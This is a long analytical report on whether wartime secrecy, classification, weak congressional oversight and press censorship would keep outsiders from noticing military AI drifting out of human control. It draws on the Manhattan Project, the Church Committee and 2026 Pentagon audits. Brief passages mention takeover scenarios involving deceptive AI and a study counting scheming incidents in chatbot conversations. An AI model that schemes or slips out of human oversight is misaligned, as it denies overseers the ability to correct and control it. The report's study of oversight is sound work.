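# Would wartime secrecy keep outsiders from noticing that AI systems are slipping from human control?

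## What AI drift is and how secrecy might hide it

AI drift is a gradual shift in which AI systems come to make decisions that people are supposed to make, without anyone having chosen that result. It can happen in a hospital, a bank or a tax office, but armed forces are a harder case because their decisions kill people and they keep so many of their records secret. In June 2026 the US Department of War announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents (programs that pursue a goal through many steps on their own) meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department promised rigorous testing and oversight.

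In peacetime, outside observers such as legislators, journalists and independent researchers do some of the checking on AI systems. A government at war makes this harder by classifying more, restricting reporters and punishing dissent. This raises the worry that people could lose control of military decisions during a war without any outsider noticing. The worry is plausible, but it depends on several separate claims, and the evidence for some of them is much better than for others.

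### What counts as drift

In a hypothetical case, software ranks possible targets for a headquarters, and an officer approves or rejects each one. In the first month, the officer studies the images and rejects one target in ten. Six months later, the officer spends a few seconds on each target and rejects almost none. No order has changed, and the regulations still say the officer decides. Richard and colleagues discuss a similar hypothetical, in which a system keeps reallocating tasks among military units. They conclude that once officers approve nearly everything, the system has in effect taken over the decision.

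AI drift is a gradual loss of human control that can happen without the system having aims of its own or deceiving anyone. In the takeover scenarios common in writing on AI risk, by contrast, a capable system with its own aims seizes control abruptly, perhaps after a period of deceiving its makers. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control, treats loss of control as a matter of degree. Drawing on 14 expert interviews, it found that operators of useful agents review outputs less critically over time and hand over authority they never meant to give. Anyone looking for drift would therefore have to watch how people respond to AI systems as well as what the systems do.

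Drift differs from delegation, in which an official gives a decision to a machine on purpose. For example, a defence ministry might order a ship's guns to fire automatically at incoming missiles. The order may be foolish, but somebody signed it and can be questioned about it. Delegating in secret is not drift either, because officials are hiding a choice they made, and one leaked document could expose it. The distinction is less clear when staff go beyond what was ordered, for instance when they have permission to sort images with a system but start letting it decide which building to strike.

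Engineers use "model drift" for a different problem, a fall in a model's accuracy as the data it meets in use move away from the data it learned from. Either kind of drift can happen without the other, since a model may lose accuracy while alert officers catch its mistakes, and officers may stop deciding while the model gets better. Improvement even contributes to AI drift, because an officer who finds fewer mistakes has less reason to look for them. Existing monitoring tools are poorly suited to detecting AI drift because they mostly track changes in input data, in a model's confidence or in its performance. Richard and colleagues judge current practice more mature for data than for the behaviour of agents.

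*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that it is always relative to who holds it and at what level. A general may still fully control whether a bombing campaign continues after the targeting staff have lost control over which buildings it hits. So drift in one office may determine who is killed in a war even while the country's leaders remain in command of it.

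### Where the idea comes from

The broadest source, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), argues that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed people's labour and cooperation, and that AI could remove that need in small steps. One pressure it describes is rivalry between states, because a country that relies on humans for its defence may fall behind one that gives more power to machines. According to the paper, people can keep losing influence even while each AI system follows its instructions exactly.

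They conclude that humans could permanently lose influence over civilisation, a far larger claim than AI drift requires. One critic objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that such gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. That objection has little force against AI drift, because an officer can stop checking a system even if it never improves again. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies the original argument to armed forces, forecasting that operations will grow too opaque and complex for people to oversee meaningfully.

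Two older studies document organisations that actually drifted, which forecasts cannot do. On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Investigators spent almost two years on the case and found no culprit. In *Friendly Fire*, Snook, an army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, explained the accident by "practical drift", which he defined as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". He concluded that everyone involved had behaved much as theory would predict.

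The sociologist Diane Vaughan made a related finding about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986. She learned from the archives that the agency had consistently followed its own procedures, though she had expected to find managers breaking rules, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Engineers knew that the rubber seals in the boosters were a problem and kept applying fixes, but as the shuttle kept coming back, the agency came to treat the problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". In her book, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she writes that engineers and managers had built a shared view that let them "carry on as if nothing was wrong". AHRQ PSNet's *Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of the book, says she also blamed the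 way knowledge was scattered among separate groups, a problem made worse by secrecy inside each group.

Both cases show that competent people in a closely supervised organisation can move far from the written rules without feeling that they have broken any. Neither case involved AI. Both became known because people died, so we can infer little from them about how often organisations drift and then correct themselves before an accident.

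### What would reveal it

Drift changes how an AI system behaves without changing its written rules, so the useful evidence is about its behavior, not the rules. Whoever runs or built the system holds most of that evidence.

| Evidence | What would suggest drift | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| How often people overrule the system | Rejections fall towards zero although the system still makes mistakes | The unit using the system, in its logs; sometimes the company that runs the software |
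| Time spent per decision | Reviews become shorter than a real check would take | The unit and the company, in the timestamps on approvals |
| Actions taken without approval | The system acts and people find out afterwards | The unit and the company, in audit logs and software telemetry |
| Incident reports | Reviewers approved errors that they could have caught | Military investigators and inspectors general; the company, for software faults; the press and public databases, for cases already exposed |
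| Whether people could still do the work unaided | Staff do the job far worse with the system switched off | Training and exercise staff, if anybody has run the test |

Collecting such records is feasible. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of air traffic controllers, who can accept, override or modify an AI recommendation, and whose systems log every action they take. Military users may be worse placed. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) warns of an "audit asymmetry", in which an armed force that can examine a system only through the supplier's documents and interfaces may be unable to reconstruct why the system suppressed or altered an output. In that case, a company's commercial secrets keep the evidence from the military itself, even before any legislator asks for it.

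The override rate is the most informative figure in the table and also the easiest to misread. Richard and colleagues point out that approval rises both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes a habit. They want armed forces to record the reasons for rejections as well as the number. Suppose an independent check finds that 2 percent of recommendations are wrong, and officers reject 0.1 percent. Even if every rejection catches a real error, the officers are catching at most one error in twenty. The 0.1 percent alone wouldn't show this, because a nearly perfect system under careful review could have the same rejection rate. An outsider also needs the error rate, which is usually just as secret.

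Incident reports have a different weakness, in that they arrive after the harm. Chin and colleagues list such lagging indicators among the ways people lose control of a process. Testing how well people work without the system could give earlier warning. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) revives an observation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made four decades ago, that the more reliable an automated system is, the less often people have to take over and the less practised they are when they must. But such a test requires switching the system off, and a headquarters in the middle of a war has good reason to delay it.

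### Shallow and deep secrets

Several practices keep this evidence from outsiders. Classification legally restricts information to people with clearance and a need to know it. Censorship places official limits, voluntary or compulsory, on what the press may learn or publish. Dissent is suppressed when staff, researchers or critics stay silent because they would lose a job, a contract or their liberty if they spoke.

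How much a secret harms oversight depends partly on whether outsiders know it exists. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew this distinction for private disputes in 1988, and *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen 2010) adapted it to governments. A state secret is shallow if ordinary citizens know that officials are withholding information from them and can roughly guess what it is. It is deep if a small group of officials in similar positions hides the fact that it exists, so that outsiders cannot learn about, check or influence what the group does with it. Most secrets fall in between, and Pozen judges how deep they are by how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how early they learn it.

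How deep a secret is also depends on how one describes it. During the Second World War, everybody expected the government to be developing weapons, but hardly anyone could have guessed that it was building an atomic bomb. In practice, depth determines whether people can ask about a secret. Unredacted's *What is deep secrecy* (2010) points out that people who use freedom-of-information law find it hard to request records they don't know exist.

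Drift fits neither category well. The public often knows that an armed force uses AI to propose options, as with Agent Network. Outsiders can easily guess that it keeps logs of approvals, so the logs are a shallow secret, and a legislator can demand them by name. Scheppele defines a secret as information that one party intentionally conceals from another. If the officers in the invented headquarters have not noticed that they no longer decide, nobody is concealing the drift, even though the secret logs contain evidence of it.

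For the public, drift that officials have not seen is much like a deep secret, since nobody outside suspects it and nobody inside knows about it to leak it. But it needs a different remedy, because Pozen's main proposals aim to make officials disclose that a secret exists without revealing its contents, and officials cannot disclose drift until they have measured it. If they measured it and then hid the result, drift would become a deep secret in the full sense.

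Outsiders could also be too easily satisfied by knowing that a program exists. Condon, a law professor at Seton Hall, has written about how illegal government conduct can be hidden by shallow secrets, where the public knows about a program but not the details of what it does. An army office might use AI to help choose targets one year and have the AI choose them itself the next. People who had heard about the earlier use might assume they still knew what the program did.

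### The argument in four premises

The case that wartime secrecy would keep outsiders from noticing drift in time can be laid out like this:

1. War widens secrecy around AI systems.
2. Secrecy removes the evidence outsiders need.
3. Insiders who hold the evidence will not notice the drift, or cannot act on it.
4. What leaks out comes too late.

Secrecy is already high in peacetime, so Premise 1, that war widens it, is less obvious than it sounds. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Goitein (2023) traced official complaints about excessive classification back to 1956. She attributed the habit to incentives, since officials face harsh penalties for failing to protect sensitive information and nobody has faced serious consequences for classifying too much. In fiscal year 2017, the last with public figures, agencies made more than 50,000 original decisions to classify something and nearly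 50 million derivative ones, in which a person carries already classified material into a new document. Pozen puts the combined total for 2008, a record at the time, at about 23.4 million. The United States had troops fighting abroad in both years, and digital records were multiplying throughout, so we cannot tell from these totals how much secrecy war adds. The premise would fail if governments at war disclosed as much about their AI systems as they had before, or if they had already been hiding everything relevant in peacetime. In the second case, drift might still go unseen, but for reasons other than war.

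Outsiders might also notice drift without the secret records, which would make premise 2 false. Bollinger and colleagues identify 12 kinds of trace that AI systems operating beyond human control might leave. They rate procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings as easy to collect and moderately informative about institutional drift. They also cite a British think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which searched more than 183,000 publicly shared chatbot conversations and found 698 credible incidents of scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. Open sources can therefore reveal a good deal. But those conversations came from users who were free to post them, and staff on a classified network are not. Bollinger and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the most diagnostic traces, such as internal logs and telemetry, are closed. Their methods have not been tested on a confirmed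 case of lost control, because there has not been one.

Outsiders may do better with simple arithmetic than with any of this. If a command announces 1,000 targets in a day, and a legislator learns that ten officers approve them in ten-hour shifts, the officers have at most six minutes per target on average. If a proper check takes half an hour, outsiders can tell without any classified logs that the officers aren't checking every target properly. A published override rate, or an overseer with clearance who could describe the trend in public, would also count against the premise that secrecy hides the evidence. The premise also fails, though less reassuringly, if nobody ever recorded the overrides, because there would be no record for secrecy to hide.

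Premise 3 is about the people inside, and it joins two claims that need different evidence. Research on overreliance, which means approving a machine's recommendations without checking them enough to catch its errors, supports the claim that these people will not notice. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites work by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who found this complacency in both experts and novices and found that training does little to cure it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews studies in which experienced programmers supervising coding agents treated an agent's stated plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These findings are about people in general and civilian software. It is an open question whether they also hold, or whether the problem is worse, inside what Ashley Deeks calls a double black box,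 a hard-to-understand AI system within a secret government activity.

The Challenger case supports the claim that insiders cannot act. Engineers at the company that built the boosters noticed the problem and advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle lifted off at 36°F. The premise that insiders can neither notice a problem nor act on it would be weakened by a secret program whose staff measured their own reliance on a machine, disliked what they found, and changed it, or reported it to an overseer who made them change it.

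The last premise is that disclosure comes too late. Pozen's standard for lateness is whether outsiders learn of a policy while they can still influence it. A plot that the public learns of just after the assassination has in effect stayed a deep secret. Drift has no such date. The nearest equivalent is the moment when taking the decision back becomes impractical, because the staff who knew how to make it have left or lost the skill. The premise therefore compares two lengths of time: the disclosure delay, from an event until outsiders able to act on it learn of it, and the time drift takes to become impractical to reverse. It would be false if disclosures regularly arrived while reversal was still possible and then brought reversal about. Whether a two-year delay is too long depends on how quickly drift reaches that point, which nobody has measured for a military AI system. A headquarters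 that still trains its officers to pick targets by hand might take the job back within weeks, so even a slow leak could come soon enough there.

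## Classified programs and what legislatures can see

Legislators have a power over secret programs that reporters and researchers lack, because they approve the funding. Under the US Constitution, the government can spend only money that Congress has appropriated. Officials who want to run a large program in secret must therefore mislead the members who approve the money or confide in some of them. The officials running the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, did both. Enough of the project's records survive to show how much a legislature could find out about a program that a wartime government was determined to hide.

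### How officials paid for the bomb

On March 11, 1942, President Franklin Roosevelt sent a note to Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed the government's wartime research. Roosevelt let work on the atomic bomb continue and demanded "absolute secrecy". According to Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*, officials came to read the phrase as a mandate for unprecedented secrecy.

At first, the War Department did not ask Congress for money in the name of the atomic bomb project. *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), dated February 25 and written by Under Secretary Robert Patterson to Henry Stimson, explains that the money came from general appropriations to the Army Corps of Engineers and from an account called "Expediting Production", which Patterson supervised. When the department needed more, its witnesses told a House subcommittee in secret session that a project existed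 and accounted for the large sums, but not what the project was. The bomb was therefore a shallow secret to those few members, who knew that something was being withheld, but most of their colleagues did not know there was anything to ask about.

The closest thing to an outside inquiry ended with a phone call. In June 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who chaired a committee on war contracts, grew suspicious of a plant at Pasco, Washington, and asked its managers to testify. The plant was being built to make plutonium. Secretary of War Stimson phoned him on June 17 and told him it was part of a very important secret development. HISTORY.com's *FDR’s secretary of war stifles Truman’s inquiry into suspicious defense plant* (2009) quotes Truman's reply that if Stimson thought it was all right, "that's all I need to know". According to Patterson's memo, the committee also once decided to visit Pasco,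 but the department refused.

By 1944 officials feared that Germany might be ahead, and diverting money from other accounts no longer seemed enough. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the congressional reporter Catie Edmondson, describes how they turned to congressional leaders. Stimson, Bush and General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, met the leaders of the House in February, and Stimson and Bush met a handful of senators in June. They asked the leaders to provide some $800 million, hide it and limit any debate. One senator learned of his meeting by telephone an hour beforehand and was instructed not to tell even his staff where he was going. Another, Elmer Thomas, wrote that he had never heard the word "fission" before that day.

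The $800 million went into a much larger military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found no one who questioned it. Only seven or eight of the 531 members knew what the clause was for.

Secrecy held less well after that. Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House subcommittee for military appropriations, often travelled to military sites at his own expense to look for waste. He realized that something unusual was going on at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, because the army would not let him in. Early in 1944 Patterson persuaded him not to insist on a visit. In February 1945 the department ran short of money again and asked another House subcommittee for permission to move funds into "Expediting Production". Patterson told its members that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far and declined to answer several other questions.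 They raised no objection, but Engel heard about it and was furious.

On February 24 Patterson and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, went to see Engel and two of his colleagues. Patterson told them he did not know the nature of the work himself. Engel replied that an appropriator had a duty to ask what the public's money was for, and that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. The House was due to debate the spending on Wednesday, so Stimson had until Tuesday night to decide what to tell Engel. Patterson recommended a rough breakdown of what the project had spent on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". He also proposed letting two senators and two representatives of "outstanding discretion" tour the main sites.

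Engel eventually visited Oak Ridge with a few other members. Roosevelt had approved the trip but died before it took place, so Truman had to approve it again. Groves wrote that the visitors were so impressed that they asked whether he needed more money, though Edmondson advises being skeptical of some of what Groves said. Still, one stubborn member with a debate coming up had won more from the War Department than the whole of Congress had in 1944.

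### The Truman Committee's other work

Truman was generally a tough investigator. The Senate had set up his committee in March 1941, after he toured army camps under construction and reported waste. It held more than 400 public hearings before it closed in 1948. In 1943 it showed that a steel company had faked quality tests on plate for ships, and that an aircraft engine plant in Ohio had sent defective engines past army inspectors. A common estimate is that the committee saved the government $10 billion to $15 billion, but nobody can check this because it depends on how much waste there would have been without the committee.

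In those cases many people held the evidence. Workers at the engine plant had seen the bad parts and could tell a senator about them. The committee could summon the managers, compare their testimony with the company's own inspection records, and publish what it found. At Pasco the committee had the same chairman and legal powers, but it made no progress. The comparison is useful because so little else differs, but it does not show that secrecy alone stopped the inquiry. Truman never tried to make Stimson testify, so we don't know whether the Senate could have compelled him. Part of the barrier was Truman's willingness to take a trusted official's word in wartime.

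That willingness did little harm in 1943, because Stimson knew what the plant was for. But when a senator asks about an AI targeting system, the official who answers may not have noticed any drift from human control. If the senator trusts that official's honest answer, both will be mistaken.

### What money, land and labour give away

A factory complex is hard to conceal. Patterson counted 120,000 people working at the project's installations and admitted that members of Congress had heard a good deal about it from their constituents. The army was struggling to recruit enough workers, and rumours spread about waste and expensive housing. The National Counterintelligence Center's official history, *Security and the Manhattan Project*, acknowledges that the rush of hiring and contracting in 1942 sped up the bomb but tended to weaken security.

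A careful legislator could infer from this that the project was enormous, industrial, urgent and probably meant to produce a weapon. Truman got further. In July 1943, a month after Stimson's call, he wrote to a former Senate colleague that he had heard the big land purchase in Washington state was for a plant to make a terrific explosion for a secret weapon.

The breakdown that Patterson offered Engel would not have told him who was going to decide whether to use the weapon, because the cost of roads and housing at Oak Ridge is the same whether a president, a general or a committee chooses the target. Patterson could therefore safely answer Engel's questions about waste without revealing anything about command, which Engel had not asked about.

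Military AI is harder to trace in this way. In *The Business of Military AI*, a study for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, Toh and Ayoub (2026) could only partly work out how much the Pentagon spends on it. The department requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026, but that figure includes the cost of entire drones and leaves out AI in many other programs. Agencies with intelligence missions may keep some or all of their AI spending secret. A Brennan Center summary puts the total since 2016 at at least $75 billion, and possibly far more.

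Even perfect spending accounts would not show legislators that an AI system was slipping from human control. Toh and Ayoub found that the Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, almost three times the original budget, on Maven Smart System, software that pulls together surveillance data and helps commanders choose targets. The growth shows that commands are using the system more. But the licence costs the same whether an officer studies each proposed target for half an hour or approves it in four seconds, and legislators don't have to vote on funding again when review times shrink.

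Labour is the exception, because a loss of human control might show up as a shortage of workers, whereas the atomic bomb project drew attention by needing so many. Congress votes on the size of the armed forces and can ask for staffing figures in closed session. With those figures and a count of strikes, a committee could repeat the earlier calculation of minutes per target without seeing any targeting files.

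### Police patrols and fire alarms

Legislators rarely go looking for problems in this way. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, a 1984 paper by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, offers an explanation that distinguishes two methods of oversight. In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of what an agency does, on its own initiative, to find violations and discourage others. It holds hearings, reads documents, sends out investigators and commissions studies. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules that give citizens and interest groups access to information and a way to complain to agencies, courts or Congress itself, and legislators respond to the complaints.

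McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members of Congress sensibly prefer alarms to patrols. A patrol takes up legislators' time, mostly on conduct that nobody objects to. An alarm brings them a complaint that some voter already cares about, and they get the credit for fixing it. In their view, Congress had left most oversight to people with a stronger interest in doing it, whereas scholars had taken the scarcity of patrols as a sign of neglect.

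The arrangement works only if somebody outside the agency can notice a violation and report it. Staff in a classified program have signed secrecy agreements and risk prison if they talk, and contractors would lose their contracts. People hurt by a mistaken strike usually live abroad, have no representative in Congress and cannot know whether software helped choose the target. If they sue, the government can ask the judge to exclude the evidence as a state secret. According to a Lawfare article on Ashley Deeks's account of the double black box, legislators may not know why an AI-powered weapon failed or whether an AI tool helped write an important intelligence report, so they may not even know which incidents to investigate.

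Some warnings do get out despite secrecy. In 1944 and 1945, Engel heard people near the plants complain about costs, but Oak Ridge's neighbours had houses and roads they could see and complain about. When an AI system drifts from human control, nobody has a reason to complain until the drift causes a visible error, and even then the error may look like an ordinary human mistake.

The reasons McCubbins and Schwartz gave for Congress to avoid patrols are stronger for secret programs, even though patrols are needed more there to make up for the missing alarms. The work takes longer because members must read files in a secure room, and they can't tell voters what they found. In *Eyes on Spies* (2011), the political scientist Amy Zegart blamed much of the weakness of intelligence oversight on Congress's own choices, such as limiting how long members could serve on an intelligence committee and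 leaving control of the budget with other committees.

### What cleared committees can do

But secrecy need not keep out every legislator. Congress can assign oversight to a committee that handles classified material under guard and has staff with clearances. Members of Congress do not need clearances because their office gives them access, although agencies still decide much of what to show them.

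The Church Committee showed that legislative investigators with access can reconstruct years of conduct inside some of the most secretive offices in the government. The Senate created the committee in January 1975, under Frank Church of Idaho, to investigate the intelligence agencies. Over about 16 months it interviewed some 800 witnesses and went through 110,000 documents. It established that the National Security Agency and its predecessors had been collecting copies of Americans' international telegrams since 1945, and that the FBI had run a long campaign to disrupt domestic political groups.

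They did so late, and under unusually favorable conditions. The telegram program had run for 30 years. In December 1974, Seymour Hersh reported in the New York Times that the CIA had spied on Americans at home, which prompted the Senate to act. American troops had left Vietnam, and Watergate had made legislators eager to confront the executive. A committee seeking the same files during a popular war would have had a harder time.

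The investigation led to permanent intelligence committees, in the Senate in 1976 and in the House in 1977. The law now requires the executive to keep them "fully and currently informed" about intelligence activities, but the executive can report only what it knows. Responsibility for oversight is also divided. The armed forces answer mainly to the armed services committees, while Maven has both intelligence and military uses. As Toh and Ayoub note, in 2023 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took over the part of Maven that analyses imagery, and military commands use the wider system to pick targets. An intelligence committee might examine how well the software recognizes a vehicle and leave the officer's approval to an armed services committee, which might assume that someone else had looked at the software.

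For the most sensitive covert operations, the president may limit notice to eight members of Congress, known as the Gang of Eight: the party leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. They can do little with what they learn. After one such restricted briefing on a surveillance program in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he felt unable to evaluate the program because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. His position was close to that of the senators in 1944. A member in that situation can judge whether a secret operation sounds wise, but could not judge an AI system's error rate alone and without notes. The law on covert action also excludes traditional military activities, so AI targeting in an open war would not normally reach the Gang of Eight.

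Special access programs, which restrict access more tightly than ordinary classification levels require, are a closer parallel to a secret wartime AI program. Since the late 1980s, a statute has required the Secretary of Defense to send the defence committees an annual report giving each program's description, budget and main milestones. The Pentagon must also notify the committees at least 30 days before starting a new one. The secretary may leave a program out of the written report if including it would harm national security, but must then inform the chair and senior minority member of each committee.

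These rules make it difficult to repeat the concealment of 1944, at least lawfully, because some legislators must learn that each program exists and what it costs. They do much less to reveal drift. The rules require notice when a program begins or its secret status changes, but not when officers change how carefully they read a screen, since on paper the program is still the one that Congress approved. A committee that wanted to detect such a change would have to request override rates and review times itself. The statute allows this, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which dealt with nuclear weapons after the war, pressed much harder for information than these rules require.

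### Military AI in 2026

In 2024 a Senate committee directed the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, to review how the Pentagon oversees the responsible use of AI. The resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence*, was published on October 14, 2026. It describes a January 2026 strategy that stressed a "wartime footing" and directed the Pentagon to become an "AI first" fighting force.

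The Pentagon's AI oversight office had filled only three of its ten authorized posts as of February, Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. Officials told auditors that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the council coordinating AI oversight across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still had no charter. By April 2026, the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its own 2022 plan.

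GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Three did not know whether anybody would continuously monitor the system's outputs once it was in use, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). If nobody monitors a system, there may be no record for a committee to demand. Bot Mutiny notes that the Marine Corps reported that the department's responsible-AI tools were not available in the classified environment. If that is true more widely, these checks are missing from the networks that outsiders cannot see.

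Ten cases aren't enough to show how common these problems are. GAO warned against generalizing from them, and by February the department had counted 378 uses of AI, a number officials thought was too low. The survey is also old, since respondents answered between June and August 2025, before the Iran war, and the results became public 14 months later. A headquarters that uses AI heavily can change its habits several times in that period.

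The department has little independent testing to rely on. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), an essay for War on the Rocks, reports that Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the department's main operational testing office roughly in half in May 2025. The office then dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. If legislators ask the Pentagon for evaluations of these systems, it may have none.

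Toh and Ayoub's study shows more clearly where secrecy itself does the damage. The military keeps its inventories of AI systems secret. Other federal agencies must submit lists of their AI uses, but the Defense Department is exempt, as GAO noted in a separate review of generative AI. Under a 2024 presidential memorandum, national security agencies must keep a list of "high-impact" uses, such as tracking people for military action by their biometric markers alone, but they don't have to show the list to Congress. Officials can also waive the required safeguards for a year at a time and renew the waivers indefinitely. In 2019 the Pentagon disclosed that no weapon had ever needed the senior review that its rules require for some autonomous systems. In 2023 it declined to say whether that was still true.

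Some members have asked questions anyway. On October 29, 2026, Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia released a letter to President Donald Trump asking for a closed-door briefing by November 11. They were mostly interested in Trump's own conversations with chatbots and whether the White House was keeping records of them, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (2026). They also cited the strike on an Iranian elementary school and the military's preparations to intercept a ship it had misidentified. News organizations had already reported all of these incidents, so the letter was fire-alarm oversight that depended on the press.

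This is also a weak form of oversight. Raskin and Garcia are the senior minority members of the Judiciary and Oversight committees, and they cannot issue a subpoena without the majority. Neither committee has primary responsibility for the armed forces. In February, the advocacy group Common Cause (2026) had called for a more direct approach, urging committees to question Hegseth about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance in both open and classified sessions.

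### Secrecy, staff and will

If the Pentagon gave every member of Congress full access to its AI records, legislators could read the inventories, the list of high-impact uses and the classified budgets. They could also learn how often officers overrule Maven, if anyone has kept count. This would be a real gain, and secrecy prevents it for most members.

Opening the Pentagon's files to Congress would not fill the seven empty posts in the responsible-AI office. GAO had already disclosed the vacancies in an unclassified report, and its earlier recommendations about the department's AI workforce were still open in 2026. Commercial secrecy would also remain, because Congress still could not see information that contractors never gave the Pentagon. Toh and Ayoub describe a 2022 review by a Pentagon technology unit, which found that contractors tended to leave sensitive information, and sometimes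 basic details of how their algorithms worked, out of the forms meant to check them.

Congress has loosened some of the requirements itself. In 1962 it began to require certified cost data on contracts above $100,000 that lacked price competition, and by 2025 it had raised that threshold to $10 million. It has also let the military buy more through flexible agreements that are exempt from many of the usual checks. Spending on these agreements grew from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. While the 2025 defence bill was pending, a Lawfare article pointed out that it would roll back cost disclosures and testing requirements. The bill's supporters reasonably wanted the military to get new technology faster, but when tests aren't run, overseers have no results to review. Deeks suspects that members of Congress have little desire for oversight when both parties think AI is the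 key to beating rivals.

There is also evidence that Congress can oversee military AI. It commissioned the GAO review, and since 2025 it has required the Pentagon to tell the defence committees when and why it waives its rules on autonomous weapons. A new steering committee on advanced AI must send Congress a report on governance and risk by January 31, 2027, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force, with exceptions for urgent defence. Five seconds is very little time to check anything, but software can log the interval, so a cleared inspector could verify compliance without knowing the mission.

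AI may also be changing the material that legislators read. Pentagon officials have boasted of using it to draft reports that Congress requires. 

Using AI to write reports for Congress could let oversight itself drift from human control, if officials stop reading closely what they sign. *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* points out that it is unclear how the department checks such drafts. In October 2026 the Pentagon also launched a pilot program that uses AI to manage classification, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes as an attempt to escape outdated procedures. The program might release records sooner, but it might also give software increasing influence over which records a legislator without special access can read.

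Most of the oversight failures that can be documented in 2026 come from poor staffing or a lack of will, and a determined committee could fix many of them without declassifying anything. But these failures dominate the record partly because auditors and think tanks can publish only unclassified information. They can report vacant posts, but if a targeting cell stopped checking its software, the evidence would appear, if at all, in logs that only a cleared overseer could request. Secrecy also makes legislators less willing to investigate, because voters don't press them about problems they never hear of.

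## Press censorship and what journalists can report

Raskin and Garcia based their letter on incidents that reporters had uncovered. Legislators mostly wait for someone else to find a problem, so whether Congress notices AI systems slipping from human control during a war depends heavily on what journalists can learn and publish.

Governments limit the press in at least four ways, and each would hide different evidence that AI systems were slipping from human control. Under compulsory censorship, an official reads a story before publication and can stop it. Under voluntary restraint, editors leave out subjects the government has asked them to avoid. Under denial of access, the government keeps reporters away from places and people. Under official supply, the government writes the story itself or chooses who tells it.

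| Method | What the public would lose | What could still get out |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory censorship | An officer's account, from the war zone, of approving targets in seconds | Stories that reporters file from places the censor doesn't control |
| Voluntary restraint | Conclusions that anyone could draw from open figures, such as strikes divided by staff | Stories in foreign papers, or from editors who refuse |
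| Denial of access | Chance remarks, follow-up questions and new acquaintances who might talk later | Whatever a reporter's existing sources know |
| Official supply | Attention to the problem and belief in it, more than any particular fact | Contrary facts, if somebody credible keeps repeating them |

The United States used all four during and just after the Second World War.

### The Office of Censorship

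On December 19, 1941, twelve days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt created the Office of Censorship and put Byron Price, the executive news editor of the Associated Press, in charge. *The war on words* (McDaniel, 1972) describes the office's two very different jobs. The first was censoring letters, cables and phone calls that crossed the border. Most of the staff, who numbered 14,462 at the peak, read mail, and anyone convicted of evading the censorship could get ten years in prison. The second was guiding newspapers and radio stations at home, which censored themselves by following a Code of Wartime Practices that the office first issued in January 1942.

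The rules in the Office of Censorship's first code were all "requests", Time reported when the code came out. The code listed 105 subjects, including the weather and war production, that editors should avoid unless an appropriate authority cleared them. The Office's *Code of Wartime Practices for American Broadcasters* (1943) reminded station managers that they were voluntary censors of their own operations. According to PBS, the rules came down to whether journalists would want the information if they were the enemy.

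A list of forbidden subjects omits whatever officials didn't think of. In June 1942 the Chicago Tribune printed a story about the Battle of Midway that infuriated the navy. A memo to the Attorney General, *Censorship of Articles Written by Press Correspondents Permitted to Accompany United States* (National Security Archive, 1942), observed that the press naturally looked to the censorship code to decide whether a story was objectionable. AI systems slipping from human control would probably be missing from such a list at first, since officials who haven't noticed the problem can't ask editors to keep quiet about it.

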